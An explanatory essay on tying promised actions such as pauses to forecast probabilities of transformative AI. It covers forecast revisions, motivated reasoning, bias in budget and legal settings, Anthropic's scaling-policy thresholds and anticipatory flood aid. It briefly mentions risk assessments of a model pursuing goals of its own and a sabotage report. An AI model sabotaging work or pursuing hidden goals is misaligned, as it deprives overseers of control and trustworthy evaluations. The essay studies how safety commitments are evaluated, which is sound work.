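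The time-horizon measure may soon be of little use for scoring forecasts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In the spring, the median expert expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Settling who was right will require enough long tasks that models haven't already mastered.

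AI test scores can rise sharply with little warning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A committee that reviewed the scores once a year could have seen a score under 1 percent at one meeting and a perfect score at the next. A rule that required action at 90 percent would also have needed to specify the set-up, because the model passed that threshold only on the adapted one.

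Forecasters have also given high probabilities to events that then happened. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A 50 percent trigger on that forecast would have gone off about a year earlier. A 50 percent trigger on the chance of a solution by 2027 might well not have gone off in time, because the experts presumably placed most of that 60 percent in later years.

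In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel laureates in most fields and can work on their own for long periods. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the prediction into a checkable claim and gave it about a 6 percent chance. At that time, Anthropic's forecast would have triggered an action tied to a 10 percent threshold, but Redwood's would not have.

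Most of these errors were underestimates, but the scored questions are too few and too similar to show how far all such forecasts should be raised to correct for this. The *AI 2027* forecasts were also too high for most of their first year.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The year in *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely date, but their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, described it in *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. That probability is high enough to trigger an action tied to a 10 percent threshold, but well short of a 50 percent threshold.

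The forecast's supporting model drew a long critique from titotal in June 2025. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon and allowed each doubling to take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together, including the first, take a finite time:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. Titotal argued that such a curve lacked support in the data and fitted past progress badly. The forecasters replied that the curve has to steepen eventually, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon.

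Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised to change the model's write-up, but he disagreed with titotal about method. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 because of the corrections and because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

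The original model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland used 2030 in his own forecast to allow for unknown mistakes. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. The model's forecast would have triggered an action tied to a 50 percent probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2029, but Lifland's own forecast would not have.

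The table shows how the two men's medians for AGI moved.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If Kokotajlo had promised in 2020 to do something irreversible once he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029, he would have had to act in 2021. By November 2025 his forecast was back below 50 percent, and a year later it was almost certainly above 50 percent again. Lifland's forecast for the end of 2032 rose above 50 percent in December 2024 and dropped below it seven months later. These reversals don't prove that either man reasoned badly, because a sound forecast can also fall back after crossing a threshold.

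Forecasters also revise their estimates for more worrying reasons. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He was unusually open in publishing this, and other forecasters probably have similar reasons that they don't record. Revisions made for such reasons would set off a trigger as readily as revisions based on evidence.

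Wider opinion also changed. Wiblin (2026) reports that more people came to expect AGI soon in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but that these expectations faded in the second half of the year, until forecasts were later than before the models came out.

A median also gives little indication of when a forecast will reach other thresholds. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast reached 10 percent in 2027, 50 percent in late 2030 and 90 percent after 2050. Under this forecast, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent would delay the date by at least 20 years.

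Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their AI 2027 scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their estimate was about 75 percent. The measure that mattered most to the scenario, how much AI was speeding up software research at AI companies, had lagged furthest behind. By their own February figures, the speedup was only about 17 percent of what they had predicted.

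### A reversal in three months

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a new way to forecast the automated coder, the AI for which a company would give up its human software engineers. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The number of months remaining is then

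5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

This gives 21 months, or about May 2028. But nobody knows the current uplift precisely. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound, based on a METR study, and that would put the date in spring 2030. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4, which would put it in September 2027. A trigger that requires the date to fall by the end of 2028 would go off with the 2027 and May 2028 dates but not with the 2030 one.

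Three months later the project revised its forecasts again because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of their scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

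If METR's estimate is right, this was a clear failure for a forecast only three months ahead, and a 10 percent trigger would have missed the outcome. Even after the revision, the group's other methods give dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, so some would set off a 50 percent trigger for the end of 2027 and others would not.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind the change. Lifland and colleagues named METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the largest single influence on their new forecasts. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

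People disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that it already has. She also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

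Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were overdue. He argues that forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because AI companies had already described how quickly their internal work was advancing. If he is right, forecasters adjusted too slowly, an error Nordhaus also found in economic forecasts. But Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in the rate make a large difference to the date.

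### Why a good short-range record is weak evidence

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were resolved within about a year. Their record shows that they can turn ordinary news into good probabilities, but it is weak evidence that their probability of AGI by 2040 is accurate to within ten or twenty percentage points.

Testing a forecaster's calibration takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a type of event a 10 percent chance, and a critic thinks the true chance is 20 percent. Over 100 independent questions, about 10 events will happen if the forecaster is right and about 20 if the critic is right. Chance typically moves these totals by three or four, so the results would probably show who is right. With a single question, both expect the event not to happen, and if it does happen, that favours the critic by only two to one. The arrival of transformative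 AI is a single question, and nobody can score it until the promised action has already proved right or wrong.

Errors that are hard to notice in short forecasts also grow larger in long ones. Suppose progress runs at 75 percent of the speed a forecaster expects, as was found in July for *AI 2027*. An event she expects in one year arrives four months late, which she might put down to an ordinary delay, but one she expects in ten years arrives more than three years late. A person who has done well on one-year questions could therefore be assuming a wrong growth rate that only a longer forecast would expose.

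The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In his earlier work on political experts, accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. He and several colleagues later scored forecasts that specialists and educated generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

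These results do not rule out useful long-range forecasts of AI, but they show that expertise helps with some subjects and not others. Tetlock's team had chosen variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Nuclear programmes take years to build, and most countries never start one, so a forecaster can rely on past rates. AI has changed quickly, and there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate a rate.

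The 2022 tournament's organisers checked whether people who were more accurate on the near-term questions had different views of long-term risks, and found no clear relationship. The near-term results therefore give no reason to put more weight on the long-range AI forecasts of either the more worried or the less worried participants.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon produce some of the forecasts itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares language models with people on questions about real events. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute's extrapolation in October 2025 was closer to Cowen's estimate and suggested that models would match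 superforecasters in about late 2026.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's later summary made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI beating the benchmark than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

ForecastBench began in 2024, so it can't yet have scored a forecast made more than about two years ahead. A model could beat every superforecaster on it and still have no record of forecasting events ten years away. But a model can answer a hundred different wordings of the same question far more easily than a human forecaster can. If it gave 35 percent for one wording of a trigger and 60 percent for another, the people drafting a promise to act at 50 percent would know before signing that the wording could determine whether they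 had to act.

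## How a stake in the answer bends a forecast

Most people who forecast transformative AI would gain or lose something if others acted on their forecasts. A company that has promised to pause if the forecast probability reaches 50 percent has a reason to estimate 45, while a campaigner who wants the pause has a reason to estimate 55. Well-informed forecasters differ by much more than ten points, so either figure would be easy to defend.

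### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one has reason to want. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the psychological research and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias comes in when they look for evidence. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, without noticing that she could also find memories to support the opposite conclusion. If the evidence against her belief is strong enough, she will usually give it up.

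On this account, a stake in the answer can bias a forecast more when the evidence is less decisive. Few people could convince themselves of a wrong answer about last year's rainfall, but the probability of transformative AI by 2035 is much easier to distort, because respectable methods give very different answers and nobody can yet score them against the outcome.

Kunda also described an objection critics had raised in the 1970s, that people may reach flattering conclusions because of what they already believed, not because of what they want. The same problem affects comparisons between AI forecasters. People who think AI is dangerous tend to join organisations that warn about it, so their higher estimates don't prove that the job changed their minds. A proper test has to assign stakes at random.

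Wanting to be accurate helps in some cases. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people relied less on first impressions if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference. If the result carries over, a company may need to tell its staff before they run the tests that they will have to defend their risk estimate.

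### One case file, two roles

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, assigned the stake at random. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver after a road accident. Half the students played the motorcyclist and half the driver. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If a pair failed to agree, the decision of a real judge who had read the same file determined the payment.

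Before negotiating, the students guessed what the judge had awarded, and a close guess earned them money or credit towards their grade. In the 26 pairs that received no special instructions, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's, a gap equal to about 70 percent of the judge's $30,560 award.

The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Their average gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. In earlier work, simply warning people about the bias had no effect. Those warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

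*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment, published in 1995, that tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. In the first group, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second. This is probably because people who know their role read the file selectively, and those who have already formed a neutral view find it harder to shift that view in their own favor.

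The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early again settled less often, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a statistical comparison that included the new data gave most of the weight to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute that result to the smaller effect and still regard the replication as successful.

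There are other explanations. A student told to represent the motorcyclist may look for the motorcyclist's best arguments because that is the task, without wanting to believe them. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the bias, since Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at 12 American law schools, note that earlier research had found self-serving judgements among practising lawyers too. For a forecast trigger, it hardly matters whether a role affects what people want to believe or what they pay attention to, because either way a company's risk assessor and a campaigner could draw different probabilities from the same test results.

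Negotiators may also choose comparisons that suit them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which the two sides tended to disagree about which other districts were comparable. The negotiators may have been bargaining rather than stating their beliefs, and they were not randomly assigned to sides. But AI forecasters face a similar choice. Someone who compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories, will expect slower change than someone who extrapolates from the last two years of AI progress.

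### Governments that forecast their own budgets

Official budget forecasts show what happens when the stakes are higher and a rule binds the forecaster. Countries that use the euro have promised to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. A government that expects to exceed the limit is supposed to cut spending or raise taxes, but it can delay both by forecasting faster growth.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with the results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table shows how much too optimistic the average forecast was.

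| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, as a share of GDP | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Economic growth, in percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Any forecaster makes larger errors further ahead, but honest errors should roughly cancel out. The errors Frankel studied were biased in one direction, and the bias grew as the horizon lengthened. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking, which Kunda's account would also predict. This matters for forecasts of transformative AI, which often look ten or twenty years ahead.

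The deficit limit seems to have made the bias worse. Two years ahead, governments bound by it were too optimistic by a further 0.9 percent of GDP. The extra bias was smaller one and three years ahead and could have been chance, although among Western European countries alone it was a clear 1 percent at three years. It appeared mainly in booms. For every 1 percent that a euro country's output was above trend, its two-year and three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.5 percent of GDP, a pattern other economists have called "planning to cheat".

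The evidence against the rule is weaker than that phrase implies. Frankel's calculation doesn't allow separately for booms in countries outside the euro, and across all 33 countries a boom of the same size added 0.26 to 0.29 percent. Some of the 0.5 is therefore probably ordinary boom-time optimism. Many of the European figures also cover only 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis made many forecasts look too optimistic at once. Forecasts in the United States and Britain, which don't use the euro, were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP three years ahead. A budget can also turn out worse than planned because politicians later spend more, even if the forecast was sincere.

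Officials were too optimistic in slumps as well as in booms, which suggests wishful thinking. If they had simply assumed that current conditions would last, they would have been too pessimistic in slumps. Instead, they treated good times as permanent and bad times as temporary. Canada, by contrast, overestimated its deficits for about a decade after adopting a stricter budget framework in the 1990s, possibly to lower the risk of missing its target. The same kind of stake can therefore make a forecaster too hopeful or too cautious, depending on which mistake would be more embarrassing.

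Chile avoided the optimistic bias. Since 2000, panels of independent experts have estimated the long-run trends on which its budget depends, including the price of copper. *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality* credits the panels and not just the budget rule. Chile is a single case, though, and copper prices rose steeply in the years after 2003, which would have made any cautious forecaster look good. Frankel's one-year figures for Chile also start in 1977, long before the panels existed, so the lack of average bias over the whole period can't show that the panels removed a bias.

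### Companies just on the safe side of a loan condition

Companies that borrow money often promise the lender to keep some accounting figure above a minimum. Common examples are net worth and the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. A company that falls below the minimum is in default, even if it has made every payment, and the lender may demand its money back or impose new terms.

In 2002 the accounting researchers Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner used a large commercial database of loans to see how close borrowers came to these limits. If nobody were trying to avoid default, about as many companies should report figures slightly below the minimum as slightly above it. Dichev and Skinner found unusually few just below the minimum and unusually many at or just above it. This suggests that managers who were about to fall below the minimum took steps to meet it.

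We can't tell from the pattern what the companies did. Some may have changed an accounting estimate, such as how much of the money owed to them they expected to collect. Others may have raised new capital or put off a purchase, which is what the lender wanted. Lenders and borrowers might also have renegotiated a limit before the company reached it. Only changing the estimate would distort the measurement.

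Borrowers also broke the conditions in roughly 30 percent of the loans, and many of those companies were not in serious trouble. Lenders set tight limits, and a breach served as an early warning that let them review the loan. A borrower can survive such a default, so it has limited reason to hide it. A company whose promise requires it to stop its main business has much more to lose, and its figures leave more room for judgment. Auditors check net worth against accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether an AI system could do a researcher's job.

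Nobody can yet run the same test on AI companies, because it needs thousands of readings near a limit and they have made only a handful of such decisions in public.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence from AI is Karnofsky's account of working under Anthropic's old pause promise. The promise covered models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research, and no model had yet crossed either threshold. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring that a model had crossed one could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic while doing little visible good for the public.

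He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked these abilities and that safeguards were on track. He said he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but that he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he was close to the decisions and admitting the pressure invites doubt about assessments his employer had already published. It is much weaker evidence about whether the pressure changed any result. He can sincerely deny that it did and still be wrong, since people who reason towards a conclusion they want usually feel objective, like the students who thought a warning about bias applied only to their opponents. He also had a stake in the story, because by his own account he had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, and the pressure was one of his main arguments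 for it.

A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the company was on track to protect its models from state-backed hackers and would pause if it failed. He had thought such protection unachievable, and Karnofsky later took much the same view. The critic was relying on his memory of private conversations and was already in dispute with the company. If his account is accurate, people inside a careful organisation believed a convenient forecast that outsiders with some knowledge of computer security did not.

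Estimates can also become too low without anybody altering a number. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a model looks weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. The omission may have been due only to haste, but a tester who hopes for a low score has less reason to retest a model that gets one.

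A stake in the answer should matter most when the evidence is hard to read. That was the case in February 2026, when Anthropic admitted that its decision about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the junior-researcher threshold was partly subjective. But crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, a much smaller burden than a pause. Anthropic was also going to publish its sabotage report either way, so it had less to gain from finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

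The change of policy also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, though it is weak evidence. Until February 2026, a model that doubled the pace of AI progress could have forced Anthropic to pause. Later that year, when such a model would no longer force a pause, the company told investors that it might soon reach that threshold. We would expect this if the old rule had discouraged such findings, but AI had also sped up in the meantime, and companies that sell shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk.

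### Reasons to want a high forecast

Other people gain from a high forecast. A charity that warns about AI raises money more easily if the danger seems close. A foundation that has moved its grants into AI safety would have to explain itself if transformative AI turned out to be fifty years away. A researcher who has predicted AGI by 2030 has a reputation to protect. They all have less money at stake than an AI company, but people also care about status and being right.

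AI companies can gain from high forecasts too. A prediction of AGI within three years helps attract investors and staff, while a finding that today's model is dangerous may delay a product. A company can therefore have reason to overstate what AI will do soon and understate what its current model can do. A 50 percent trigger might go off too early if it is tied to the company's public forecast, and too late if it is tied to the company's own safety tests.

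An outside reviewer may have a stake in a favorable or an unfavorable answer. Karnofsky says Anthropic has had difficulty finding suitable reviewers because many of its employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Hoping for those donations gives a nonprofit a reason to be lenient, although one that raises money by warning about AI also has a reason to be harsh.

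There is less direct evidence about campaigners and funders than about Anthropic. The closest is Lifland's admission that he shortened his timelines partly because of the people around him, but this concerns social influence more than personal gain. Campaigners also have a reason to avoid false alarms, since people stop listening to those who raise them. The lack of testimony could mean that the pressure on campaigners and funders is weaker, or only that nobody has written about it as openly as Karnofsky did.

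People who have already made a sacrifice have another reason to keep their forecast high. Someone who left university or stopped paying into a pension because they thought AGI was near would have to accept that the sacrifice was a mistake if it were not. The psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster found a similar effect with small bets at a Canadian racetrack in 1968. They asked 69 people who were about to place a two-dollar bet how likely their horse was to win, and 72 others who had just placed one. The typical rating on a seven-point scale was about 3.5 before the bet and 4.8 after it, although nothing about the horses had changed. However, Knox and Inkster did not randomly assign people to be asked before or after betting, and betting two dollars is a much smaller commitment than risking a career.

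The famous evidence for a much stronger effect has not held up well. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group near Chicago centered on Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Some of them had given up jobs or possessions. Festinger and his colleagues, who had secretly sent observers to join the group, reported that when no flood came, the most committed members believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

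In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a critique based on newly available archival papers. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, that it soon broke up, and that Martin took back her prediction. He also found that the researchers had influenced the group by making up psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Not everyone lost their faith, since Martin continued as a spiritual teacher for decades under another name. But one group, steered in part by its observers, is too little evidence to conclude that sacrifice generally strengthens belief.

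The case for commitment after sacrifice therefore rests on milder findings, like those from the racetrack. They suggest that someone who has quit a job over AI may be a little too slow to drop the forecast, but not that the person would ignore all evidence against it. The Harvard graduate who designed a degree around short timelines, for example, later moved from a median of three years to five. The same effect should apply to people who build AI, since an engineer who has spent ten years on it would have to give up a great deal to conclude that the work was reckless.

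A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters had less reason than most AI researchers to talk up AI, and they underestimated its progress by more. A forecaster's stake in the answer is a reason to check the reasoning more carefully, or to give the estimate less weight when nobody can check it, but it isn't a reason to assume the opposite.

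### Shading, redefining and rewriting

Someone who wants to avoid or hasten a promised action can skew the estimate, redefine the event or rewrite the rule. The example in the table is a promise to pause once the chance of AGI by 2035 passes 50 percent.

| Distortion | To avoid the pause | To bring it forward | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading the estimate | Say 45 percent when the evidence supports 55 | Say 55 percent when the evidence supports 45 | Almost nothing |
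| Redefining the event | Decide that AGI must also do physical work | Decide that an AI able to do most software jobs is enough | A change of wording, if the original was precise |
| Rewriting the rule | Raise the threshold to 70 percent, or drop the promise | Lower the threshold to 30 percent | The change itself, if the promise was public |

Shading the estimate is the easiest method to hide, but it can move the figure only as far as the forecaster can justify. A company whose honest estimate is 52 percent can probably justify reporting 48. If its honest estimate is 85 percent, it would have to change the event or the rule instead. Outsiders are more likely to notice that, but by then the promise may have been failing to serve its purpose for years.

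Governments also rewrote the deficit rule for euro countries after France and Germany broke it. European finance ministers suspended the proceedings against the two countries in 2003, and governments loosened the rule in 2005. Supporters argued that the original limit was too rigid in a downturn. Frankel agrees that simple limits have this fault, so the change was partly justified, though it was also convenient for the countries that had broken the rule.

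Changes to Anthropic's policy are similarly hard to classify. After dropping the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, Anthropic specified in April 2026 that the remaining one means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling overall progress is probably harder, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. It may well be one, and an ambiguous threshold is easier to interpret in one's own favor than a precise one.

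Karnofsky thinks people should judge such revisions on their merits instead of treating any loosening as a breach of faith. He says rigid promises can tie a company to measures that do little for safety, and staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. Both points are fair, but a company often reconsiders a promise's merits when keeping it is about to become expensive. It is then in much the same position as a student who learned which side to play before reading the file.

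Making it harder to distort one part of a promise can increase the pressure to distort another. For example, an escape clause that lets a company continue if its competitors are careless removes some of the temptation to deny that a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund observe that a company relying on Anthropic's old clause would instead have had a reason to argue that it was adding little to the risk that others were already creating. How much risk a company adds is also an estimate, and it is even harder for outsiders to check because it depends on what competitors are doing in private.

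## Warning systems that are triggered again and again

Humanitarian agencies act on forecasts of floods, droughts and storms many times a year. In this practice, which they call anticipatory aid, an agency and its donors agree beforehand on a forecast, a trigger threshold, a list of actions and the money to pay for them. When the forecast passes the threshold, the agency acts without waiting for the disaster. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries that year and released almost $120 million, or about $12 for each person reached.

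The forecasts usually come from weather and river services, which lose nothing when an agency acts on them. These services therefore have less reason to bias an estimate than an AI company that would have to pause its own work because of its forecast.

### The July 2020 floods in Bangladesh

In 2020 the United Nations tried anticipatory aid along the Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is known in northern Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger with two stages, both based on forecasts for one gauging station.

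The first stage required a forecast, made ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the river would stay for three days above a level it reaches about once in five years. The forecast met this condition on 4 July. This stage released no cash, but staff of the World Food Programme (WFP) began telephoning poor households on existing aid lists to check their details. The second stage required a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, and the forecast met this condition on 11 July. WFP then sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to the mobile-money accounts of 23,434 households. More than half of them got it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the station. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, the UN's emergency cash arrived 100 days after the peak.

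So the less certain forecast set off only phone calls, which would have cost little if the river had stayed low.

WFP had no time to run a randomised trial. It had contracted only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing, and Pople and colleagues used them for comparison. Ten to 12 weeks after the transfers, they surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had not.

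| Outcome | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Moved livestock to safety before the flood | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | about 11% |

The last row shows the largest effect, but its evidence is the weakest because it comes from a smaller survey five months later that relied on people's memories. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in the paid households were eating better. The two groups were similar in most respects that Pople and colleagues could check, but the paid households had slightly more schooling, and people who keep an account working may be better organised in other ways. The payment may also have served as a warning, since only 60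 percent of the unpaid households said they had received a warning.

### Is early money better than late money?

The Bangladesh study compared giving cash with giving none, so it can't show whether the same cash would have helped as much after the flood. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to get money either within days of a flood's peak or at least a month later. When only the early group had been paid, its food consumption score was 2.4 percent higher than the later group's, and its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Once the later group had also been paid, the two looked much the same, so early payment helped during the crisis without leaving people worse off afterward.

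Larger payments may help more. In the International Rescue Committee's randomised trial in north-east Nigeria, households that got cash before a flood took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than households paid afterwards. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?* puts the Nigerian payment at $400, compared with $41 in the Bangladesh trial and $115 in Nepal. It argues that early money protects livelihoods when people face a severe loss, can afford to prevent it and have an obvious step to take in time, such as reinforcing a shelter, and that otherwise anticipatory aid is mostly ordinary aid delivered sooner.

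None of these results measures the cost of a false alarm. In the trial by Christian and colleagues, the flood came and both groups had been chosen before it, so the trial couldn't show how much money early action sends to places that stay dry. Pople and colleagues think the benefits in Bangladesh probably outweighed the cost of false alarms because forecasts for the Jamuna are very accurate. They add that money sent before a flood that never comes still helps poor families.

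The threshold for acting is lower when the action has value even after a false alarm. Suppose an action costs 20, would avert a loss of 100, and is worth 15 to the people who receive it whether or not the flood comes. A false alarm then wastes only 5, so the threshold under the cost-loss rule falls from 20 percent to 5 percent.

### Budgeting to act in vain

The Red Cross calls an action "in vain" if the extreme event does not follow, and it plans for a certain number of these actions. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) explains how the Red Cross set triggers in north-eastern Uganda, where the forecasts were much less reliable than in Bangladesh.

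Disaster managers from the Uganda Red Cross discussed what it would cost to act successfully, to miss a flood and to act in vain. They then said how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. They settled on about five for three actions: handing out water containers and chlorine tablets, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to high ground. They dropped a fourth action, evacuation, because about a quarter of them would not accept any false alarms.

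The researchers then defined a flood as river flow in the highest 5 percent of daily flows, a threshold they chose after comparing modelled flow with disaster records and newspaper reports. They also set how long each action stays useful. Chlorine tablets last a household 30 days, so handing them out still counts as a success if the flood comes three weeks after the forecast date.

Finally, they checked the forecasts against the only river gauge in the area, which had 2,014 days of data. Because floods are rare, they resampled the record 10,000 times to see how much better the result might have looked by chance. With a trigger at 50 percent, there was a 19 percent chance that more than half of all actions would be in vain in the long run. That chance was 24 percent with a trigger at 30 percent and 18 percent with a trigger at 70 percent. With so few floods on record, choosing a stricter threshold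 made little difference.

The managers' tolerance for false alarms is also questionable. Accepting five in ten implies that a successful action is worth only about as much as a false alarm wastes, which seems low for clean water in a flood. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues note that people often say "50 percent" when they mean they don't know. The system still went into use and first triggered in November 2015, and the region reported flooding afterwards.

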